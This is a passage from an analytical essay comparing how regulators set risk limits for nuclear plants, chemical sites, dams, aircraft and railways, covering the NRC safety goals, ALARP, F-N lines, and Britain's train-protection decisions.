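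Analysts use death statistics to turn these percentages into yearly probabilities. Each year, an American has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer. A thousandth of each is 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The goal for prompt death is four times stricter because cancer kills four times as many Americans as accidents do, not because prompt death is considered worse.

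The result also depends on whom the average covers. For prompt death, both the 1983 trial version and the final policy averaged the risk over people living within one mile of the site boundary. If nobody lives that close, analysts using the final policy must assume that someone lives a mile away. For cancer, the trial version covered everyone within 50 miles, and the final policy cut this to 10. The larger circle has 25 times the area, and most people in its outer part would receive little radiation even in a bad accident. Excluding them raised the average risk, which made the goal harder to meet. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the shorter distance and pointed out that the cancer goal protects individuals, because it doesn't depend on the number of people affected. A reactor outside a city and one in a desert can both meet the goal, even if an accident at the first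 would kill far more people.

Checking a design against either goal is hard because an analyst has to estimate the chance that the fuel melts, that the containment building then fails, that the wind carries the release towards people and that they don't leave in time. The last steps are the most uncertain, so the NRC sets surrogate limits on the earlier ones. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release, one that escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. EPRI describes core damage as the surrogate for the cancer goal and early release as the one for the prompt-death goal.

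The surrogates protect people as well as the goals do only if an accident is unlikely to kill any particular neighbour. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years and has a 1 in 20 chance of killing an average person within a mile, that person's yearly risk is 1 in 2 million, which is exactly the goal. For cancer, core damage once in 10,000 years meets the goal of 1 in 500,000 if it gives an average person within 10 miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer. The NRC's staff chose the early-release figure by working back from the health goal. The core damage figure cannot have been derived from either 0.1% objective, because the advisory committee proposed it in 1980, before the Commission had settled on them. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the core damage figure would have one core-damage accident a century on average.

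Someone whose risk exactly met the American goals for both kinds of death would face a total risk of about 1 in 400,000 a year. This is one-fortieth of the British limit and a quarter of the British benchmark for new stations, but higher than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. The gap is smaller in practice because the British limit applies to the most exposed person, while the American goals concern an average neighbour. The NRC also uses its goals to test whether its regulations as a whole are adequate, and licenses each plant on compliance with those regulations.

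### Where dread could have entered

The NRC used everyday risk as a baseline but still had to choose what fraction of it to allow. It chose 0.1%, whereas the British limit for the public would be about 20% of an American's yearly risk of accidental death, 200 times as much. The Commission conceded that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be a significant addition, but defended the figure as low enough that people near a plant "would have no special concern due to the plant's proximity". That is a prediction about how people would feel, so perceived risk had some part in the choice. Caution about the calculations may have mattered more, since the Commission also stressed how little anyone knew about severe accidents.

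The advisory committee's 1980 proposal made more explicit concessions to public feeling. It gave slightly more weight to accidents that kill many people at once (a coefficient of 1.2, where 1 means no extra weight). It would have had operators spend up to $5 million to avert an early death and $1 million to avert a later death from cancer. It also suggested that, given how people saw nuclear power, society might be willing to pay more for reactor safety than for many other things. The 1986 policy did not include any of this as a numerical objective.

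Public feeling had a clearer influence on the effort to prevent core damage. As Three Mile Island showed, an accident can wreck a reactor and harm nobody outside, so a goal that counts only deaths would give such an accident almost no weight. The 1986 policy committed the NRC to preventing these accidents, partly because they "can erode public confidence in the safety of nuclear power" and destabilise the industry. The Atomic Industrial Forum had likewise argued that limiting core damage would spare people near plants some stressful events. The large financial loss from a melted core also helps explain the policy. EPRI later proposed a core damage target ten times stricter for new designs and called it an investment protection goal. The Commission applauded the target but refused to require it.

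The NRC also requires strong containment even where core damage is very unlikely. For some new designs, it accepted an objective that the containment should fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. The advisory committee opposed letting operators make up for weak containment with a more reliable core, because sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures made it hard to prove that a core would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. The containment requirement therefore makes safety less dependent on risk estimates that are hard to verify. The same approach would make sense for any hazard whose worst accidents are too rare for their frequency to be measured.

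The NRC did not keep every strict rule it proposed. Its 1986 policy proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years. NRC staff then found that any workable definition of "large" would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and in 1993 the Commission let them stop trying to define it.

The NRC also has no numerical goal for land contamination, although people have good reason to fear an accident that makes land unusable for decades. Its staff discussed such a goal in 1997 and again in 2000, when they advised against it because the methods for predicting contamination were too weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission considered the matter again but decided only to update its guidance on weighing costs and benefits.

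### The weight given to cost

In Britain, dread can influence safety spending more through the ALARP duty than through the ceiling on risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that the duty's test of whether a cost is grossly disproportionate applies to every industry, and that the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011. The law therefore gives nuclear power no special weighting. But because "grossly" has no fixed value, a cautious regulator or a nervous operator can spend much more on one hazard than on another without breaking any rule.

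By a rough calculation, the expected deaths from a modern station would justify little spending on safety. Suppose 100,000 people live nearby and the station exposes each of them to a 1 in a million risk of death a year. That is one death every ten years on average. At HSE's 2001 figure of about £1 million per death prevented, removing the risk entirely would be worth £100,000 a year, or £6 million over a 60-year life. Even if a cost had to be ten times the benefit to count as "grossly" disproportionate, the limit would be £60 million. An operator who spends more than that to protect the neighbours must be counting other harms, such as lost land, or not weighing costs against benefits.

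A government taskforce found many cases of the second kind. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, published in November 2025, describes costly measures that go far beyond what ALARP requires and reduce risks far below everyday standards, often with little or no cost-benefit analysis. One operator told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money. It did so partly because it believed the regulator would disapprove, although the regulator said that nobody had asked.

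The taskforce attributes this excess to weak financial incentives, a shortage of experienced staff, and operators' fear of delay or a damaged reputation if they challenge a regulator. Public dread may contribute to that fear, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect, and several of these causes could produce the same excess in an industry that nobody dreaded. According to EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, the designers of the UK EPR, a large modern reactor, adopted safety objectives that match HSE's broadly acceptable level, which is a hundredth of the maximum tolerable risk to the public. NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government has accepted all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

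Nuclear cost-benefit analysis also seems to reflect a deliberate value judgment about future people. Economists usually discount future costs. At 3% a year, a death 200 years from now would count for less than a three-hundredth of a death today. HSE noted that the nuclear industry and its regulators had regarded the resulting policies as inappropriate. Since its earliest days, the industry's policy has been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people now. This policy matters because radioactive waste lasts so long, and one can defend it without appealing to dread of radiation.

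### The comparison with coal

Besides the two percentages, the NRC's policy includes a qualitative goal that the risk to society from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than the risk from "viable competing technologies", which in the 1980s mainly meant coal. In its 1980 proposal, the advisory committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor can generate in a year. The committee proposed limiting nuclear power to the bottom of that range, 10 cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, with a goal of fewer than two. At the top of the range, a coal plant would kill 20 times as many people as the proposed nuclear limit.

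The record since then favours nuclear power even more strongly. Our World in Data, an Oxford-based research group, estimates that coal causes about 250 deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours and nuclear power about 0.3, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The nuclear figure depends on how many later cancers one attributes to Chernobyl, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, coal would still be about 80 times deadlier.

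HSE pointed out that people who turn down one risk usually end up with another, and it asked readers to judge nuclear power against the alternatives. A limit expressed as a share of all accidental deaths leaves out this substitution. If strict rules make reactors so expensive that utilities burn coal instead, more people can die even though the reactors meet the limit. The NRC could do little to prevent this. It could hold nuclear power to coal's death rate, but it has no authority over coal plants. The nuclear limits look fairly moderate by themselves, so the strongest evidence that society treats the two hazards inconsistently is the number of deaths it has tolerated from coal.

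### What the American overhaul changes

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to license reactors faster and adopt "science-based radiation limits". The changes since then have mostly concerned how the agency reviews designs and controls radiation doses. In October 2026 it finished a rule that lets companies support a licence application with test data from reactors built under Energy Department or War Department programmes, though applicants must still meet all the NRC's safety requirements. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The NRC had not yet finished a much larger licensing overhaul, the 553-page proposal described in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

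The NRC has also proposed dropping the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that a graded system would replace it, with stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the legal maximum. The maximum would stay the same. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was removing ambiguity without lowering safety standards, and expected no major changes at existing large reactors.

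Neither the October rule nor the radiation proposal changes the safety goals, and as of the NRC's 2025 history, the policy statement containing them had not changed since 1986. But the radiation proposal would remove ALARA, the duty to keep doses as far below the legal limit as is reasonably achievable. British experience suggests that such a duty can matter more than the limit itself. The risk near British reactors is about a hundredth of the British ceiling, at least partly because operators have a duty to keep reducing it. Without ALARA, American operators would have less reason to keep doses well below the limit, although the NRC expects its remaining standards and industry practice to keep them there.

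## Chemical plants and dams: stricter limits for accidents that kill many

The American nuclear goals are the same however many people live near a reactor. Regulators of chemical plants, dangerous cargoes and dams often add a limit that depends on how many people a single accident could kill. Some of these limits also give a death in a large accident more weight than a death in a small one. The amount of extra weight varies enormously between countries, and it isn't clear that the public wants any.

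### How an F-N line works

Analysts start by listing the accidents a site could have, with an estimate of how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For any number N, they add up the yearly frequencies of all the accidents that would kill N or more people. This total is F(N), and the regulator's limit on it has the form:

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

C sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent a sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get larger. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, the limit is a straight line that slopes downwards, and a larger a makes it steeper.

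Hong Kong's limit for hazardous installations has C = 0.001 and a = 1, while Belgium's has C = 0.01 and a = 2. The two limits are equal at 10 deaths and diverge for larger accidents. The expected deaths below are calculated as if every accident at the site killed exactly the number shown.

| Deaths in the accident | Yearly limit, a = 1 | Expected deaths a year | Yearly limit, a = 2 | Expected deaths a year |
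|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 |

With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the tolerated number of expected deaths stays the same. With a = 2, it must be 100 times rarer, so the tolerated number of expected deaths falls by 90% with each tenfold increase in the accident's death toll.

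Both formulas come from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a review of limits around the world by Sandia National Laboratories. It describes a = 1 as "risk neutral", but also reports that the International Maritime Organization recommends the same slope to express risk aversion. The difference is mostly in wording. Here, catastrophe aversion means an exponent above 1, which requires large accidents to be rarer than their death tolls alone would.

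Whatever the exponent of an F-N line, a site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however safe it is elsewhere. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, cite a proof by Evans and Verlander that this amounts to judging each site by its worst point alone. Suppose the only possible accident at one site would kill 100 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000. That is twice the chance Hong Kong allows, so the site fails, with 0.002 expected deaths a year. Another site could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve lies exactly on Hong Kong's line throughout. It passes, although its expected deaths are 0.0075 a year, nearly four times as many.

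### What regulators have set

In Britain, HSE limits the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site to 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit is a single point, and a line through it with a = 1 has C = 0.01. The Dutch limit for hazardous sites is quadratic, with C = 0.001 and a = 2, and counts deaths outside the site. For accidents killing 50 or more people, it allows a chance of 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British limit.

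| Upper limit | What it covers | Formula | 10 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, dangerous goods transport | Communities near roads, railways and ports | 0.1/N | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain, HSE's point extended with a = 1 | One major industrial site | 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong | One hazardous installation | 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
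| Belgium | One installation | 0.01/N² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | One fixed site | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland | One fixed site, or 100 metres of road tunnel | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Dam regulators use similar charts. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal, F-N charts are the most widely used criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in dam decisions. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the American West, chose an "f-N" chart instead. The f is the probability of a particular failure, rather than the running total for all accidents of that size or larger.

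The choice can change whether a dam meets the limit. Suppose a dam could fail in two ways, each with a yearly chance of 8 in a million, and one failure would kill 100 people and the other 120. Plotted separately, both are within a limit of 0.001/N. Added together, they make a 16 in a million chance of killing 100 or more people, which exceeds the limit of 10 in a million at 100 deaths.

Tailings dams, which hold back mining waste, fail much more often than hydroelectric dams. Oboni and Oboni, in *Aspects of Risk Tolerability, Manageable vs. Unmanageable Risks*, estimate that about 1 in 1,000 tailings dams failed each year around 1979 and 1 in 5,000 around 1999. For hydroelectric dams, they estimate a yearly rate between 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 100,000. They also estimate that a catastrophic tailings failure kills about 80 people on average. If HSE's line applied to tailings dams, the highest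 tolerable chance of such a failure would be 1 in 8,000 per year, so even the 1999 rate would be too high.

Oboni and Oboni argue that society punishes industries that exceed limits like these, citing the nuclear moratoria after the Fukushima accident. But they looked mainly at industries already known for major accidents, so the pattern is weak evidence that the limits match public feeling.

### How much of the gap is real

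For accidents killing 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues give a range from one in a million a year in Britain to one in 100 billion in Switzerland. The range comes from the Sandia review, but the review's British formula, 0.0001/N, where N is the number of deaths, gives one in 10 million. The gap is therefore a factor of 10,000, not 100,000. Both countries' figures are lower lines, which mark broadly acceptable risk. The upper lines do differ by a factor of 100,000 at 1,000 deaths.

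A large part of that difference comes from what each limit covers. The British transport limit applies to a whole community near a route, while the Swiss one applies to each 100 metres of road tunnel. If each of the 100 sections in ten kilometres of tunnel carried exactly the permitted risk, the total would be 100 times the Swiss figure, and the gap at 1,000 deaths would shrink from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of 1,000. Over 100 kilometres, the two limits would be identical at 10 deaths but would still differ by a factor of 100 at 1,000. Adjusting for distance cannot remove that last factor, because it comes from the exponents.

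Limits for fixed sites are easier to compare, since each covers one site. At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch and Swiss limit is 10,000 times stricter than HSE's extended line. Part of this gap may come from how regulators use the limits. A British operator under the ceiling must still satisfy ALARP, whereas the Dutch chart has only one line, with "acceptable" directly below it. For British transport, the lower line is 1,000 times below the upper one, so this difference could explain much of the gap, but not why the Dutch limit tightens faster as the death toll rises. Dutch and British regulators seem to disagree about how bad large accidents are, which fits Rapeli's finding that limits depend more on the country than on the industry.

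The choice of unit can also affect safety directly. The Dutch transport limit applies per kilometre, and analysts check only the riskiest kilometre of a route. A long route can therefore pass even if its expected death toll is higher than that of a short route that fails. The Federal Railroad Administration's review recommends judging the whole route, partly because a limit that grows with distance favours longer journeys.

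### Reasons to count disasters more heavily

An accident that kills many people at once can do harm that the same number of separate deaths would not. The 1999 fire in the Mont Blanc road tunnel killed 39 people, damaged the tunnel, closed it for a long time and congested traffic over a radius of more than 300 kilometres. A larger disaster may kill the people who would have led the recovery, which is why the American President and Vice President don't fly together. When a village loses most of its inhabitants, the survivors also lose their neighbours, school and employers, and nobody can restore the community. People may also lose trust in the regulator that let the accident happen.

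These harms are real, but they don't depend only on the number of deaths. In the early 1980s, many proposals for measuring an accident's harm to society made it proportional to N^a, where N is the number of deaths and a is usually above 1. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, argued that no function of the number of deaths was justified, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. Three Mile Island, for example, would score zero under any of these formulas because it killed nobody at the time. If trust is what matters, a regulator needs to consider what an accident would reveal about the technology.

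A regulator who can't predict the disruption from each possible accident may still want a rough allowance for size. That allowance should bear some relation to the disruption, and a = 2 is very large. With a = 2, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as 10,000 accidents that kill 10 each, or 100,000 deaths in all. At HSE's 2001 figure of about £1 million per death prevented, the harm from the single accident beyond its 1,000 deaths would have to be worth about £99 billion. An accident that left a region uninhabitable might cost that much, but most fires and explosions would not.

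Giving extra weight to disasters can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures. One removes a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people, and the other removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 10. The second prevents ten times as many deaths on average, but the first scores ten times higher if the regulator weights each accident by the square of its death toll (N²).

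Concern for the bereaved can even favour having people die together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four that must fly and has four aircraft to choose from, one of which has a fatal defect. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them will certainly die and the other three will be bereaved. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die, and otherwise they all live. Each person's risk of death is the same either way, but flying together almost removes the risk of bereavement. A community is not a family, but the example shows that the loss to survivors doesn't always make the larger accident worse.

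### What people say they want

In most experiments, people have not shown a preference for avoiding disasters. If they had, a regulator might follow that preference without measuring any disruption. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13, people leaned towards accepting larger but rarer accidents. Three found catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

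Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% agreed, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents. In Rheinberger's study of road safety, people's choices implied an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths, so an accident that killed six people counted about as much as 4.5 single deaths.

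Some of the other results are weaker evidence about attitudes to catastrophe than the count suggests. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and leave the other half at 15%. All but one chose equal shares. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal shares make the death toll slightly more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3, which no participant could be expected to notice, so people almost certainly chose equal shares because they seemed fair.

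Wording also strongly affects people's choices. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save exactly 200 of them, and the other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were worded as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but when the same outcomes were worded as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Because such preferences can reverse with the wording, they are a poor basis for choosing an exponent.

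Two of the three studies that found aversion involved special cases: one asked about nuclear accidents, which people dread, and the other questioned 22 senior French administrators responsible for local safety. Swedish officials were also more divided than the Swedish public. About 40% of the officials wanted to prioritise preventing large accidents and about 40% small ones, whereas the public favoured preventing small ones. Steep F-N lines may therefore reflect the concerns of the people who set them, who can expect to be held responsible for a disaster.

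This evidence undermines the claim that the public demands a steep line, but it doesn't show that a steep line is wrong. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all the choices about lives were hypothetical. People may also accept large accidents because they cannot feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If so, their answers don't reflect a considered judgment about how much those deaths matter.

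### Extending the line to millions of deaths

The formula's line can be extended to larger death tolls. At one million deaths, Hong Kong's version would allow a yearly chance of 1 in a billion, and Belgium's 1 in 100 trillion. For an accident that killed all 8 billion people alive, the limits would be about 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 6 billion trillion. Because their exponents differ, the two limits are a factor of 100 apart at 1,000 deaths and a factor of 800 million apart at extinction. But regulators chose these exponents for accidents at single sites, and evidence about a fire that kills 100 people can hardly settle which exponent is right for extinction.

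Nobody could show that a technology met such limits, either. Oboni and Oboni report that many industries put the boundary of a credible accident at a yearly chance somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Most regulators end the line well before it reaches frequencies as low as those limits. Hong Kong and Belgium don't permit accidents that could kill more than 1,000 people, and the Swiss upper line ends at 10,000 deaths. The chart that Oboni and Oboni reproduce has a separate region for very unlikely accidents with more than 1,000 deaths, which calls for "intense scrutiny" instead of a pass or a fail. An outright ban avoids the choice of exponent, but it requires a frequency of zero, which is no easier to prove.

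Each hazardous site gets its own risk limit, which makes sense when different sites endanger different towns. But activities that could kill everyone all endanger the same people, so they would have to share one limit. AI companies would have to share a limit in this way if several of them each built systems that could cause a global catastrophe.

The reasons for extra weight grow stronger with the death toll up to some point, because a disaster that kills millions could destroy the courts, insurers and hospitals that normally help survivors recover. But extinction would leave nobody to grieve or to lose trust in a regulator, so the harms that justify a steep line for chemical plants would be absent. Fairness also stops being a useful guide because, as Rheinberger and Treich note, outcomes are most equal when either everybody dies or nobody does. A preference for shared fates may be reasonable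 when dividing up a serum, but it doesn't justify preferring a risk of extinction.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for giving extra weight to catastrophes that could kill hundreds of millions of people. In his example, a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of 200 deaths, but he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times worse than losing 200 people. The judge Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but counted only the people alive at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers such figures much too low, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

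Bostrom's argument depends on how much future people matter, which regulators did not have to decide when setting limits for chemical plants. Someone who gives future people no weight could still want a very strict limit on extinction risk. A yearly risk of death of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for one person, but the same risk of everyone dying together amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

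## Aircraft, trains and cars: different standards for a travel death

Aircraft, trains and cars all take people where they want to go, so their benefits can't explain much of the difference in how strictly governments treat them. But a train or air crash can kill many people at once, and the passengers can do nothing to prevent it, while drivers have some control over their own safety. If public feeling about these differences justifies stricter standards for trains and aircraft, people should be willing to spend much more to prevent a death on a train than a death on the road. British researchers have asked people directly to choose between the two.

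### Where one in a billion comes from

The aviation limit began as a piece of arithmetic for Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft designers, British officials in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents as about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these, which gave a target of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved onerous. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning failures or combinations of failures that would normally destroy it, and divided the target equally among them:

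1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the figure. The figure applies to each failure condition, not to the whole flight, so an aircraft with 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic systems failure once in 10 million hours. The calculation excludes pilot error because the FAA doesn't think anyone can yet estimate its probability. Separate rules cover some other dangers, such as an engine that bursts and throws out debris. The FAA says its numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

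The British limit for people near a large plant is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. Someone who flies for 20 hours a year faces a 1 in 50 million risk from a single failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which is 5,000 times lower. The risk from 100 such conditions is 1 in 500,000, or 50 times lower than the British limit, and the risk from all causes at the 1960s accident rate would have been 1 in 50,000, or five times lower. A pilot flying 800 hours a year at the 1960s rate would have faced a risk of 1 in 1,250, close to the 1 in 1,000 that HSE treats as the limit for workers. Most of the apparent severity of "one in a billion" therefore comes from dividing up an ordinary accident rate, and the derivation makes no allowance for dread or lack of control.

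The aircraft standard doesn't clearly involve catastrophe aversion either. A failure that could kill a small number of people is allowed up to once in 10 million flight hours, a hundred times as often as one that would destroy the aircraft. If the first would kill two people and the second 200, the limit tightens exactly in proportion to the deaths.

Designers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. They can't rely on a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Like the American requirement for strong reactor containment, these rules protect people against errors in the risk estimate.

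The airline accident rate is now much lower than the one the officials started from. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 38.7 million flights in 2025. There was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). If an average flight lasts two hours, the 2021–2025 rate is about one fatal accident in 11 million hours. That is roughly one-eleventh of the 1960s rate for severe accidents, but still about 90 times the rate of one in a billion hours.

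A passenger's risk of dying is a little lower than the accident rate, because some people survive fatal crashes. ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport* gives the five-year average for this risk as 0.12 per million flights. Someone who takes ten flights a year therefore has about a 1 in 830,000 chance of dying in a crash each year.

### What a prevented death is worth on the road

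Road planners have no equivalent of the one in a billion limit. They choose safety improvements using the value of preventing a fatality, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) gives the example of an improvement that would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average it would prevent one death, though nobody can say whose. If those people would pay an average of £20 each for the improvement, the value of preventing a fatality is £20 × 100,000, or £2 million. This figure describes what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for £2 million.

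The evidence behind the official British figure is weaker than its use suggests. In 1982, interviewers asked 1,103 people how much more they would pay for a safer coach or for a safety feature in a car. The average answers implied between £1.2 million and £2.2 million per death prevented. But over a third of the people who offered to pay anything gave the same amount for a large reduction in risk as for a smaller one, so it is doubtful that they were valuing the reduction at all. In 1988 the Department of Transport chose £500,000, partly because a higher figure would have shifted money away from schemes that shortened journeys. A 1997 study of 167 people produced estimates from about £0.5 million to £1.6 million, and the government chose roughly £1 million. By 2010 the figure had risen with national income and prices to about £1.65 million.

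No British regulator sets a threshold for the overall risk of driving. HSE's limits apply to organisations that control a hazard, and a regulator can order a chemical company to change its plant or close it. On the roads, millions of drivers create the risk for themselves and each other, so there is no operator that a regulator could order to stop. A government could nearly eliminate road deaths with a speed limit of 10 miles an hour, but few people would accept the longer journeys. Instead, the government sets rules on matters such as vehicle design and drink-driving, and judges road improvements by their costs and benefits. Unlike HSE's framework, these measures set no maximum risk for any one person. The average road risk is below HSE's limit for the public, but a motorcyclist's may be far above it.

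### Britain's decisions on train protection

In December 1988 two trains collided at Clapham Junction in London after a wrongly wired signal showed green instead of red. Two more crashes during the inquiry killed five people in one and two in the other, StrategicRISK reports. British Rail, the state-owned operator, was by then planning to install automatic train protection (ATP) throughout its network. ATP continuously checks a train's speed against the limit set by the track and signals, and brakes the train if it is going too fast or is about to pass a red signal. ATP would not have prevented the Clapham crash, because the driver had obeyed the signal.

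Two pilot schemes showed that ATP worked but was very expensive. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) estimates that over 20 years it would have cost £482 million and brought safety benefits of £57 million, of which £25 million came from fewer casualties and £32 million from less damage and disruption. At the 1994 road value of £784,000 per death prevented, £25 million equals about 32 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death and later years discounted. Net of the savings on damage and disruption, ATP would have cost about £14 million per death prevented, or 18 times the road value.

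In March 1995 the Transport Secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that fitting ATP to the whole network was "not justifiable because the costs far outweigh the benefits" (Hansard, 1995). He said the accidents that ATP could prevent caused only about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. He was looking at cheaper measures, including a device to stop drivers from setting off against a red signal, which could deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. He also asked for work on a system that would brake trains approaching a red signal too fast.

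That work led to the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which intervenes only at particular places instead of supervising the whole journey. In 1997 seven people died at Southall, in west London, after a driver passed a red signal. Another driver did the same at Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, and 31 people died (Dyer, *The future for UK train protection systems*). Ministers had already put regulations requiring TPWS before Parliament on 10 August 1999, according to Hansard (2000), but the crash led them to order a new review of train protection.

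TPWS was also poor value by the road standard. By Evans's figures, it cost about £11 million for each death prevented, nearly nine times the value then placed on preventing a road death. Hansard (2002) reports that the official assessment had used a higher value for rail deaths, £2.65 million in 1997–98 prices. Even at that value, adjusted for later prices, the benefits would have been little more than a third of the cost.

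| System | Cost | Safety benefits | Benefit per £1 or $1 spent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ATP, 1994 estimate | £482 million | £57 million | 0.12 | Refused |
| British TPWS, 2002 estimate | £550 million | £99 million | 0.18 | Required by regulation |
| American equivalent of ATP | $13.2 billion | $674 million | 0.05 | Required by Congress in 2008 |

The ALARP duty can't easily justify TPWS. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that the railway inspectorate's rule of thumb allowed costs of up to about three times the benefits where individual risk was low but an accident might kill many people. ATP's costs were over eight times its benefits, and TPWS's were over five times. Parliament avoided the question by requiring TPWS in specific regulations. Congress similarly required a train protection system by law after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008, and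 the American railway regulator concluded that Congress had "in effect set its own value" on that system.

Evans thinks the duty has become distorted. Its test of "gross disproportion" comes from a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, for which his widow had received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. When a life was valued so low, it made sense to require employers to spend well above that value to prevent a death. By 2009 the official value of preventing a death was about 60 times the widow's compensation in real terms, but the wording of the test had not changed. Evans, Jones-Lee and Spackman see little remaining reason for the word "gross", since the modern figure already reflects how much people want safety.

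TPWS seems to have worked well. Evans found that from its installation in 2002 and 2003 to early 2012, there was no fatal accident of the kind ATP would prevent. His later analysis, *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (2020), found no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns in the twelve years to 2019. Any further system is therefore harder to justify on safety grounds, because fewer deaths remain to prevent. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff reports in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) that the full ATP system under discussion after Ladbroke Grove would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million for each passenger's life saved. Most of its supporters defended it for its expected commercial and performance benefits, not for safety.

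### What people choose when they see the trade-off

In 1994 British Rail formally adopted a higher value for preventing some deaths than others. It used the road figure, about £715,000, where passengers or staff had substantial control, such as on a station platform. It used £2 million where many people were at risk, where they had little or no control, or where the risk was already high. Without consulting passengers, British Rail based the higher figure on the judgement of experts and experienced decision-makers, who allowed for dread, lack of control, blame and the possibility of a disaster.

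In early 1994 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes ran 30 discussion groups for London Underground, each with six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. Most participants rejected the idea that deaths in one large accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Participants also compared two programmes with the same cost, one preventing 25 to 30 deaths in small Underground accidents over 25 years and the other preventing the same number of deaths on the roads. Of the 218 who answered, 41% preferred the Underground programme, 15% preferred the road programme and 44% thought them equally good.

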